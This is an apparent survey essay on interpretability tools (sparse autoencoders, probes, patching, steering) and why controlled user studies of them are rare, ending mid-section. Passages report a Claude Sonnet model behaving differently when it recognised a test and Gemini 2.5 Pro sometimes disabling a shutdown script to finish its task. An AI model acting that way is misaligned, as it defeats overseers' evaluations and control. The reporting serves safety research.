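# Controlled user studies in mechanistic interpretability: why they are rare and what they could show

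## Interpretability tools, their intended users and what a controlled study is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations in order to explain its behaviour. Engineers choose how a modern AI model learns, but they do not choose what it learns and cannot simply read it from the billions of numbers that training produces. Most testing is black-box, meaning that a tester enters inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers inside the model instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as having knowledge that can be used to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

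That definition includes a person who does the predicting or controlling. An internals-based tool, meaning any tool that shows a user a model's internal state or lets the user change it, could be perfectly accurate without helping its user. A controlled user study tests whether a tool helps by assigning people other than its makers to work with or without it and comparing their results. Such studies are rare in mechanistic interpretability, although researchers often justify the tools by saying that they will help people oversee AI.

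### Looking inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that refine them. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain these ideas to non-experts in *PatchLens* with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model continues with "Paris", so its activations must at some point carry information about the right city.

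A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, perhaps the Eiffel Tower, perhaps French things in general. Single neurons would be the obvious place to look, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space of activations, on the assumption that an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of them:

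h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. In their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that finds such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It rewrites each activation h as a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

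‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the rebuilding step. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using too many features at once. Afterwards a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, "Eiffel Tower" for instance. The label is an inference from examples, and it can be wrong. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does, and that in a badly tuned SAE between 10 and 50 per cent of features hardly ever activate.

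A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict one chosen property, such as whether a text is about France. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model's later layers may not use it.

The *logit lens* needs no training. A model converts its final-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" gives "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third. The reading is approximate because middle layers don't necessarily store information in the format the last layer uses.

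Probes and the logit lens only read activations. *Activation patching* changes them, in an experiment that takes three runs. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs a matching prompt about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome". In the third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Paris", as it does with that layer-20 activation, the activation was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else.

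Researchers can repeat such interventions across many parts of a model to map a *circuit*, the subset of components and connections that together produce one behaviour, such as recalling which city a landmark is in. Circuits are rarely complete; according to Barez and colleagues, they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction v with some strength α, which changes the activations h to h + αv. The direction might be the SAE's Eiffel Tower feature, or the average difference between activations on texts about the tower and on other texts. At some intermediate strength, the model starts bringing up the tower unprompted, while a weaker setting has no visible effect and one that is too strong produces gibberish. This is good evidence that the direction influences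 behaviour, though adding it may also disturb other features.

### Who the tools are for

Sharkey and colleagues expect interpretability tools to have a wide range of users: engineers who build and test AI systems, scientific experts, policy-focused auditors and ordinary end users. End users might catch a chatbot's errors by watching a dashboard of the internal features behind its answers.

These people need different things. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, match each audience with the output it could act on. Developers want methods for removing or strengthening a particular behaviour, while an engineer who has put a model into a product wants to know why it fails there. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, which a map of pixels won't show. End users need a reason in plain words, and auditors and policymakers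 need a summary of the whole system. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" serves none of them very well. Orgad and colleagues use it as their example of a result too raw even for a developer trying to fix a bug.

According to Lincroft and colleagues, designers built most existing tools for machine-learning researchers, and the supporting code libraries require users to know how language models are implemented. A researcher's success with a tool is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would succeed with it. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that an explanation clear to a domain expert may be opaque to an interpretability researcher.

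### One audit, done two ways

Suppose that a company uses a language model to score job applications, and that an auditor has to find out whether the scores are biased. A research team has built a viewer that lists the SAE features active on any text. (The company, the viewer and all the numbers are invented.)

In a *researcher-as-user case study*, people who built a tool or know it well use it on an example they chose. Here, a member of the team opens the viewer on some applications, notices that a feature labelled "career break" is active on the low-scoring ones, steers it down and finds that the scores rise. This is evidence that the viewer can expose a bias of this kind, at least once, when used by someone who knows it well. But the researcher may have tried several other examples without finding anything, and she knows from experience which labels to distrust. She might also have found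 the same bias in ten minutes without the viewer, by giving the model two copies of one CV, one with a career gap added.

To run the audit as a controlled user study, the organisers train the bias against career breaks into the model themselves and don't disclose it. This type of exercise is an *audit game*, and the hidden bias is the *planted behaviour*. The organisers recruit 80 professional auditors who have never seen the viewer. They randomly assign 40 to use the viewer plus ordinary chat access to the model, and the other 40 to use chat access alone. Each auditor has two hours and then writes down what the bias is. If 24 of the 40 auditors with the viewer are right, and 16 of the 40 without it are, the *uplift*, or increase in success rate from the tool, is 60 per cent minus 40 per cent, or 20 percentage points. Barez and colleagues propose the same subtraction as a standard measure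 for explanations, using the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

Recruiting outsiders keeps the makers' expertise from affecting the result. Random assignment matters because auditors who volunteered to use the viewer might well be keener or more skilful, and their success would then be wrongly credited to the viewer. Since the organisers planted the bias, they can also mark each answer right or wrong, whereas researchers in a case study have only their own sense of having found something.

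The *comparison condition* is what the participants without the tool use instead. It can be nothing, ordinary chat access or a rival tool, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given level. Participants working alone were right 46 per cent of the time. Those who saw an AI's recommendation were right 68 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation for it were right 74 per cent of the time. Accuracy with the explained recommendation was therefore 28 percentage points higher than for people working alone, but only 6 points higher than with the recommendation and no explanation.

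A study's size also limits what it can show. With 40 auditors in each group, an observed uplift of 20 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 41 points, so the invented study has not ruled out that the viewer is useless. Its *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real, is a little under one half for a true rise from 40 to 60 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would take nearly 100 auditors per group. A *null result*, in which a study detects no difference between its conditions, may therefore mean either that the tool has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

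### How close the test comes to real use

Explanations can be tested without professional auditors, and sometimes without any people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the tests into three levels.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a tool with real people doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with a tool meant to help them diagnose. The task can be a shortened or partial version of what the experts normally do. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the comparison to include explanations written by humans.

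*Human-grounded* evaluation has people do simplified tasks. The participants are typically lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the method on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features it uses. Reconstruction error and sparsity, the two terms in the SAE's training objective, are scores of this type.

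Scores computed without human participants rely on experiments with people for their justification. Sparsity, for example, is a sensible proxy only if someone has already shown that people cope better with sparser explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after this kind of validation, but also accept them when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

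The invented audit belongs at the application-grounded level because its auditors are real, but its artificial bias makes it less realistic than a study at that level could be. Nobody knows every bias in a model that a company already uses, so nobody could fully mark the auditors' answers in an audit of one. An artificial bias gives the organisers a known right answer, though there may be no way to get one without giving up some realism.

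Buçinca and colleagues used photographs of meals to test how much a simplified task reveals about the real one. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about each plate. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and an explanation. The explanations either showed similar plates or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. People predicting the AI's decisions preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while people making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. A researcher who ran only the prediction experiment would therefore have chosen the style that people doing the real task liked less.

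### Rating, liking and performing

Studies with people also differ in what they measure: whether participants rate an explanation as helpful, whether they like the tool, or whether they do the task better with it. Questionnaires often cover both of the first two, but these ratings don't measure task performance. For example, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) has participants rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" and, in a separate category, with statements that the agent's explanations helped them understand.

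Users' ratings of their own understanding and trust are easy to change. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at visualisations of AI behaviour with and without explanations written by a language model, and both perceived understanding and perceived trust were higher with the explanations. The participants may have understood more, but perceived understanding measures only how well people feel they understand.

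Other research suggests that users' opinions of an explanation may not reflect how much it helps them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reviews counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change to the input would have produced a different decision. Participants consistently rate these explanations favourably, but several studies that measured understanding objectively found no improvement.

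In the meal experiment, the style of explanation that participants tended to prefer gave the same participants less protection against the AI's mistakes. Of those who made their own decisions with explained advice, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and on average they trusted it more. When the AI's advice was wrong, though, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists and 63 per cent of the time with similar plates. Guarding against such mistakes is more or less an overseer's job. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to check, so people skipped the checking and followed the recommendation.

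Only 65 people saw both styles of explanation. They were crowdworkers judging plates of food, and the AI was a simulation with no internals to inspect. The main results did hold when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up. They don't conclude that ratings are worthless. Trust and preference may predict whether people will look at an explanation at all, and an auditor who dislikes an interpretability tool presumably won't use it.

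## How rare controlled user studies are, and why researchers test their own tools

The largest count of human studies covers explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a database of academic papers and preprints. Their broad search found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close synonym. A narrower search kept the 253 that also mentioned people testing something or giving feedback. Three people then scored each of those papers by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128 of the rest, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

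The other 109 papers used phrases such as "human feedback" but never tested their explanations on anyone. In some, people had only supplied training data or labels for a baseline. In others, the authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment.

The 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low. The narrower search found only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 40 participants" and used none of the listed phrases. It would also have missed a paper that described its experiment only in the body. Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the search excluded. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share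 only to 7 per cent, but the factor of ten is an illustration, not a measurement of the real error.

Smaller surveys give higher figures. Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five had tested its method with users. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to survey the literature and put the share at 11 per cent. Its survey left out venues for human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, where such experiments are more common. For machine-learning research, a share of between 10 and 20 per cent therefore looks more plausible than 0.7 per cent.

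All these figures include any study with people, however small or loosely designed, so controlled user studies must be rarer. Some of the 128 papers had only two or three participants, all domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

No count seems to exist for mechanistic interpretability alone. Suh and colleagues' search would have missed much of the field, because it required either a word like "interpretability" right beside "AI" or "machine learning", or the abbreviation "XAI". An abstract about the mechanistic interpretability of language models may contain neither. In *Position*, 19 per cent of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, but the figure of 11 per cent with user studies covers all topics. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review meant to map the field's tools, recorded each tool's technique, the type and size of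 model it was for, and whether its code was open, but not whether anyone had tried the tool on users.

The closest thing to a count of these studies covers only steering. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues knew of only two works that had measured any outcome for users. In one, 12 people tried a visual tool for exploring a language model's features, and the researchers mostly assessed its usability. In the other, 190 people rated how emotional a steered model's text seemed to them. Neither tested whether steering helps anyone do a task better. Labarta and colleagues themselves interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, without a comparison group. Their count did not come from a systematic search, but Lincroft and colleagues give a similar picture. They found that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from non-mechanistic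 methods, mainly ones that score how much each part of an input mattered. Most of it also comes from applications other than language models.

### A field modelled on natural science

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, introduced the "Circuits" research programme, which Barez and colleagues count among the origins of modern mechanistic interpretability. The essay describes interpretability as a field with no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a shared test for comparing methods, while those with a background in human-computer interaction (HCI) might prefer user studies.

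Olah and colleagues proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers study a neural network much as biologists study an organism, and make falsifiable claims about it. For example, they studied a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle, and found that earlier neurons tuned to similar angles excite it while those tuned to opposite angles inhibit it. Anyone who understands this circuit should be able to predict what will change if the weights are edited. This is a demanding test, and researchers can run it without any other participants.

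The essay criticizes interpretability researchers for often asking whether a method was useful when they could have asked whether they were learning true statements, though it does not reject user studies. It ends by defending qualitative work with the example of the microscope, which languished for about fifty years. That changed when Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen, including the first picture of a cell, and he didn't need to show that other people performed better with a microscope.

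A researcher who thinks of her tool as a microscope is its natural user, which may be why the field has worried so little about the shortage of outside testing. But the essay can't be the main cause of the shortage, because most work in explainable AI has other origins and also rarely tests its explanations on people, even though it often promises explanations for ordinary users.

### Checks that need no users

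Mechanistic interpretability researchers do test their explanations, mostly by intervening on the model. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a researcher who thinks she has found the component that compares items when a language model sorts a list. If she is right, she should be able to alter that component and make the model swap two chosen items without changing its other behaviour. Success is evidence of *faithfulness*, meaning that the explanation matches what the model computes. In the survey that found user studies in 11 per cent of explainability papers, 56 per cent of papers claimed to have tested faithfulness.

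Researchers have good reason to prefer such tests to asking people whether an explanation looks right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews a series of embarrassing findings, including that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model, can still look plausible after someone has randomised the network's weights. A person who approves of such a map is approving of something unrelated to what the network learned. This history is not an argument against controlled user studies, because they measure whether people get more answers right when they have the explanation.

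Software now does some of the expert's checking as well. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research. Its checks include reproducing the results from the code and testing whether they generalise. Human experts who followed the same checklists spent an average of 2.2 hours on each evaluation. The agent mostly agreed with them but missed 20 issues that they found. It saves time in checking whether a research result holds up, but nobody in the comparison was using the research to oversee a model.

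An accurate result can still mislead its reader. For example, a successful patch supports a claim about only one activation in one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues point out that experts keep this limit in mind automatically, but the tool's output does not show it. They cite earlier research on other kinds of explanation in which both end users and machine-learning practitioners drew conclusions that the methods did not support. A faithfulness test cannot detect this kind of error because it lies in the reader's interpretation.

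### What the field rewards

According to Orgad and colleagues, a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, researchers have to show that a new method beats older ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. A team that spends months on a user study therefore risks a null result with little prospect of reward.

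Their main figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning. For 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable, meaning roughly that it did not help anyone decide or do anything outside interpretability. These papers were submitted to a workshop on this subject, so the share might well be higher in the field at large. On the other hand, one reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper. The figure also doesn't directly measure how common user studies are, since a paper can be actionable without one. It is better evidence for the general complaint about impact than for the claim that publication incentives are to blame.

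Suh and colleagues provide a little evidence that urging researchers to test with people does not achieve much by itself. In 2017, Miller and colleagues criticised explainable AI for neglecting human evaluation and the social sciences. Of the 253 papers that passed the narrower search, 11 cited this critique, and only six of those included a human evaluation, about the same rate as among the papers that did not cite it. Eleven papers are far too few to measure an effect, but five of them cited the critique and still tested nobody, which suggests that knowing about it is not enough. HCI venues publish more user studies, which also fits an explanation based on incentives, though researchers there differ in their training as well as in what their reviewers expect.

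### Cost, expertise and access to models

*Position* suggests that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, but describes this as anecdotal. For the PatchLens study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited non-experts through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid each $12 for a session of about an hour. They approved 70 submissions, so they paid the non-experts about $840 before the platform's fees, a small sum in AI research.

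The work around the sessions took much more effort than the sessions themselves. The team first ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, then piloted a complete version of the tool with ten more, whose average usability rating was well below the usual benchmark. The researchers then revised the tool, wrote a 13-question test, consulted two instructors about the test and obtained ethical approval. The participants they had to exclude after the study included four who had resubmitted the screening survey with altered answers until they qualified. With the remaining 61, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.2 questions out of 13 between the two groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many participants, though paying them would still cost less than $3,000.

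Professionals are more expensive and harder to recruit. The hypothetical audit in the previous section needed nearly 200 auditors to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point uplift. At two hours each, that is close to 400 hours of skilled work, or about $40,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, and auditors who know language models are scarce. Researchers often use other participants instead. Suh and colleagues found many papers that had tested college students on explanations meant for people such as doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. They are not persuaded by the objection that representative participants are hard to find, because researchers use the standard machine-learning datasets even though those were also slow to collect and also contain human biases.

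Most interpretability tools require specialist knowledge of models and code, so they are hard to test on anyone else. Removing the need to program solves part of this problem. The philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop could pose a question and write a prompt without much trouble, but they found the results hard to evaluate and struggled to design an experiment that would support a general conclusion. One was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". When a patch leaves the model's answer unchanged, a researcher can treat that as a finding about where information is not stored, but a beginner cannot tell it apart from the effect of a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

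If untrained participants fail with a research tool, the result is difficult to interpret, because the tool may be useless or the participants may have needed a week's training. The organisers can recruit trained people instead, but in a small field many will know the makers or their work. They can also rebuild the tool for beginners, as Lincroft and colleagues did, but then they are testing the rebuilt version.

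Limited access to models is another barrier. Most methods need a model's weights and activations, and Orgad and colleagues observe that the powerful models behind many safety concerns are often proprietary. A university HCI group might know how to run a user study but be unable to run it on those models. Staff at the companies that own the models have access, which makes them the obvious users of their own tools. For models with openly available weights, the barrier has largely gone. Participants in Lincroft and colleagues' study worked in a web browser with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which ran remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that also offers a 405-billion-parameter model. Limited access therefore does not explain why so few people have run user studies on open models.

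### Training in human-subject methods

A machine-learning education doesn't usually teach people how to run a fair experiment on human participants. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many interpretability researchers have this skill, so the evidence for a shortage is indirect. Some of it comes from the quality of human studies in explainable AI. Suh and colleagues found many that asked participants little more than whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others had participants choose between the authors' explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Many papers did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. Someone trained in experimental psychology would be unlikely to make these mistakes, although an author in a hurry might make them knowingly.

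The field also has little systematic knowledge of its own users. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (November 2025) describes an interview study that could help. The investigators, three of whom later worked on PatchLens, planned to interview researchers inside and outside the field for 15 to 30 minutes about how they use mechanistic interpretability and where they run into trouble. The team does not appear to have published the results. The user research that Lincroft and colleagues report as the basis for PatchLens comes from the philosophy students.

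### What a case study can establish

Most evidence that these tools are useful therefore comes from case studies in which the researchers are themselves the users, and some of these are impressive. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested one of its Claude Sonnet models for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time. It had apparently recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with those on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, and the researchers could resume looking for misalignment.

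One success is enough to show that a use is possible. The case also involved a real problem in a proprietary model, with behaviour that nobody had planted, which a controlled study would struggle to match. Failed case studies are informative too, because if the makers of a tool can't get anything out of it on an example they chose themselves, there is little point in recruiting 80 auditors to test it.

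But researchers can be wrong about whether they succeeded at all. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some were bound to give significant results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where an interpretability method returns an explanation for a network known to contain nothing relevant.

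Such a network is easy to make by replacing all its trained weights with random ones. Two of the paper's three experiments use BERT, an older language model from Google. In the first, probes tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations at each layer. On the trained model they beat random guessing comfortably at every layer, which a researcher might report as evidence that BERT represents sentiment throughout. The paper then repeats the procedure on B = 100 randomised copies of BERT and computes

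p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

A small p means that randomised copies rarely do as well. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies, although the later layers showed a clear trend towards outperforming them. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test. Probes can do well on randomised copies because even a random network turns different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn that the activations for "dreadful" go with bad reviews, even though training did not put that information there.

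The same problem affects the tools that a human overseer might use. The paper cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The researcher in the invented audit, who saw a feature labelled "career break", could perhaps have found an equally sensible label in a network that had learned nothing. She then steered the feature down and saw the scores rise, which is much better evidence. It still isn't conclusive, because exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even with causal methods.

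Checking for dead salmons takes little computation. Several of the proposed comparisons need no retraining and take no more computation than a single run of the model, so researchers have little excuse for omitting them from a case study. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which would include much of what *Zoom In* defends. It also exempts usability studies, which measure what people understand. An explanation that passes the test reflects something the network learned, but it might still not help an auditor.

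Even if the success is genuine, a reader needs to know how many attempts lay behind it. A team that tries a viewer on 20 models and writes up the only one on which it worked has a success rate of 5 per cent, but its report may look the same as that of a team that succeeded first time. The team could fix this without outside participants by publishing a log of every attempt, but the log would not show whether other people could do the same. The Anthropic researchers knew which activations to compare and what a successful result would look like, and a newly hired auditor might know neither.

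Another method might have worked too. For example, more realistic test prompts might also have stopped the Sonnet model from recognising the evaluation. Such doubts are reasonable, because Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. A researcher can make this comparison by herself when the outcome is a model's behaviour, but not when it is a person's discovery. Once she has used the viewer to find the bias against career breaks, she can't search for it again without the viewer as if she didn't know the answer.

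## Calls to judge interpretability by its usefulness

An interpretability tool can help someone build a better model, such as a hiring model that no longer marks people down for career breaks, or it can better inform a person, such as an auditor who learns that a model has this bias. Only the second benefit has to be tested with people. Since 2023 several researchers have asked the field to judge its work by usefulness, but most of them would accept evidence of either benefit. Only Orgad and colleagues state plainly that some claims need human subjects.

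### Usefulness as an engineer sees it

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, set out an early version of the demand in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve blog posts. He complained that researchers often interpret a result without testing their interpretation. For example, if a picture generated to activate a neuron looks like a dog, Casper considers it only a hypothesis that the neuron detects dogs. Finding that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs is still too weak, because the neuron may be doing something more complicated. He accepts the hypothesis if removing the neuron leaves the network unable to classify dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but doesn't affect anything else it does.

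Casper wants to know how well a tool helps "humans or automated processes" to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, to control the model through deliberate edits, or to replace it with something simpler. To see how often researchers ran such tests, he looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. He judged that none of the four he found had connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a small sample, and one of them was mainly theoretical, but he did not pick them to suit his argument.

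The words "or automated processes" make human participants optional. Casper doesn't think having participants is enough either, and criticises a paper that measured how easily people could form hypotheses about what neurons do, since an easy hypothesis may be false. He also thinks the field relies too heavily on human labour, and would rather have software generate interpretations and people screen them, if people are needed at all. Belinkov, in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, also advocates automation and AI agents. Casper and colleagues did, however, use people in their own benchmark, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). They planted hidden triggers in image-recognition networks and measured how often a tool's pictures helped someone choose the right trigger from a list.

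### How much an explanation has to cover

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the participants agreed that the field's work was not yet useful for tasks outside interpretability, but disagreed about how far it was from being useful. One participant wanted every line of research to have either a task on which its results improve over time or a clear argument for why it will be useful later. The same participant was willing to support uncompetitive methods for a while, provided that someone eventually compared them with the alternatives.

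Much of the dialogue concerns how to score an explanation of a model's component. Researchers can replace the component with a simple program that does only what the explanation describes, and then measure the model's prediction error, or loss L. They compare this with the loss of the intact model and with the loss when they replace the component's output with its average:

share explained = (L_average − L_program) / (L_average − L_intact)

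If the program does the component's job perfectly, the share is 100 per cent. One participant's best example was a single component of GPT-2 Small, an old and weak language model. An explanation of that component recovered 77 per cent, and a narrower version recovered 30 to 40 per cent.

Another participant thought that explaining a large model would require a score of about 99 per cent. On this scale GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4, because basic skills such as grammar account for most of the improvement in loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score 90 per cent while covering only what GPT-2 Small can do, and leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 a safety concern. The first participant found this compelling but doubted that anyone would reach 99 per cent, and suggested that the important differences between models may lie in a few places. If so, a partial explanation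 that covered those places could be very useful.

The measure sets a stricter standard than plausibility, but it compares a model with a program. An explanation that recovers 77 per cent of the loss gets the same score whether or not anyone besides its author can understand it.

### Tasks in place of technical scores

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position, which Neel Nanda's team reached after some disappointment with its own work. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The researchers learned more when they used SAEs for specific tasks. For example, they found that their prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar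 data was mostly false. SAEs did help to find things that no one had thought to look for. The team still cut back its SAE research, because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment.

Google DeepMind now recommends that each project have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a *proxy task*, something measurable today that tracks progress towards that goal. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a test guards against false insights, but a true insight can still be useless, so the test must be tied to a goal that matters. The team's main example is Anthropic's work on the Claude Sonnet model that recognised its safety tests. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. With steering, the measured rate of misalignment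 was about 8 per cent. SAE features did no better than a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

The team regards this as a success in controlling a model that it understood very incompletely. It also recommends trying the simplest method first, including methods that don't use the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, and the model seemed confused by conflicting instructions. They added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time. Researchers running a user study could therefore credit an internals-based tool with discoveries that people might have made by reading the model's written reasoning, if the comparison group had no access to it.

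One of the proxy tasks is an audit game in which "blinded researchers or investigator agents" look for a hidden goal. The game tests understanding, as Google DeepMind says, but it is a controlled user study only if the investigators are people and some of them work without the tool.

### Decisions that people would not otherwise have made

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work *actionable* if its insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight. Read literally, this definition requires a comparison condition, because observing only people who have the insight doesn't show what they would have decided without it.

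Actionability varies along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action, and *validation* is how much evidence they have that it works. In the invented hiring audit, saying that an SAE viewer "could help auditors" would score low on both. An instruction to open the viewer on the 20 lowest-scoring applications, list the features they share and test each one with paired CVs would be concrete but unvalidated. A study showing that auditors who follow the instruction find more biases would validate it. Orgad and colleagues don't dismiss work that scores low on both, because later, more practical methods often build on it.

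They sort actions by what each one affects, and the need for participants depends on the type:

- **Changing a model's output.** Developers might remove bad training data, edit the model's weights or steer it. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare such methods with ordinary alternatives like prompting, and to check that the changes leave unrelated behaviour alone. None of this needs participants.
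- **Deciding how to use a model.** A doctor might override a diagnosis, for example. The most direct measure is whether explanations improve people's decisions, their speed or how far they rely on the model. This "typically requires human-subject evaluations", which Orgad and colleagues call critical because earlier research suggests that explanations do not reliably help. Some decisions of this type can be automated, such as passing a question to another system when a model's activations suggest an error.
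- **Shaping future practice.** Interpretability might inform regulation or the design of new models. Here the test for policy is whether it makes new kinds of oversight feasible, at a lower cost than blunt measures like pausing deployment and in a form that non-experts can follow. Orgad and colleagues propose no experiment for this, although whether a regulator can follow a summary is also a question about people.

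Their closing checklist is less demanding. They tell researchers to implement the proposed action themselves, where possible, and demonstrate its effects. That is suitable for an edit to a model, but for a tool meant for auditors it amounts to a case study with the researchers as users. The last item is whether explanations are useful for the target audience, but a team in a hurry could easily tick it on its own judgement.

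### Steering tests without participants

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, show how far researchers can get in testing usefulness without recruiting users. They took 500 concepts from a list of SAE feature labels and tried to make two of Google's Gemma models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

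score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

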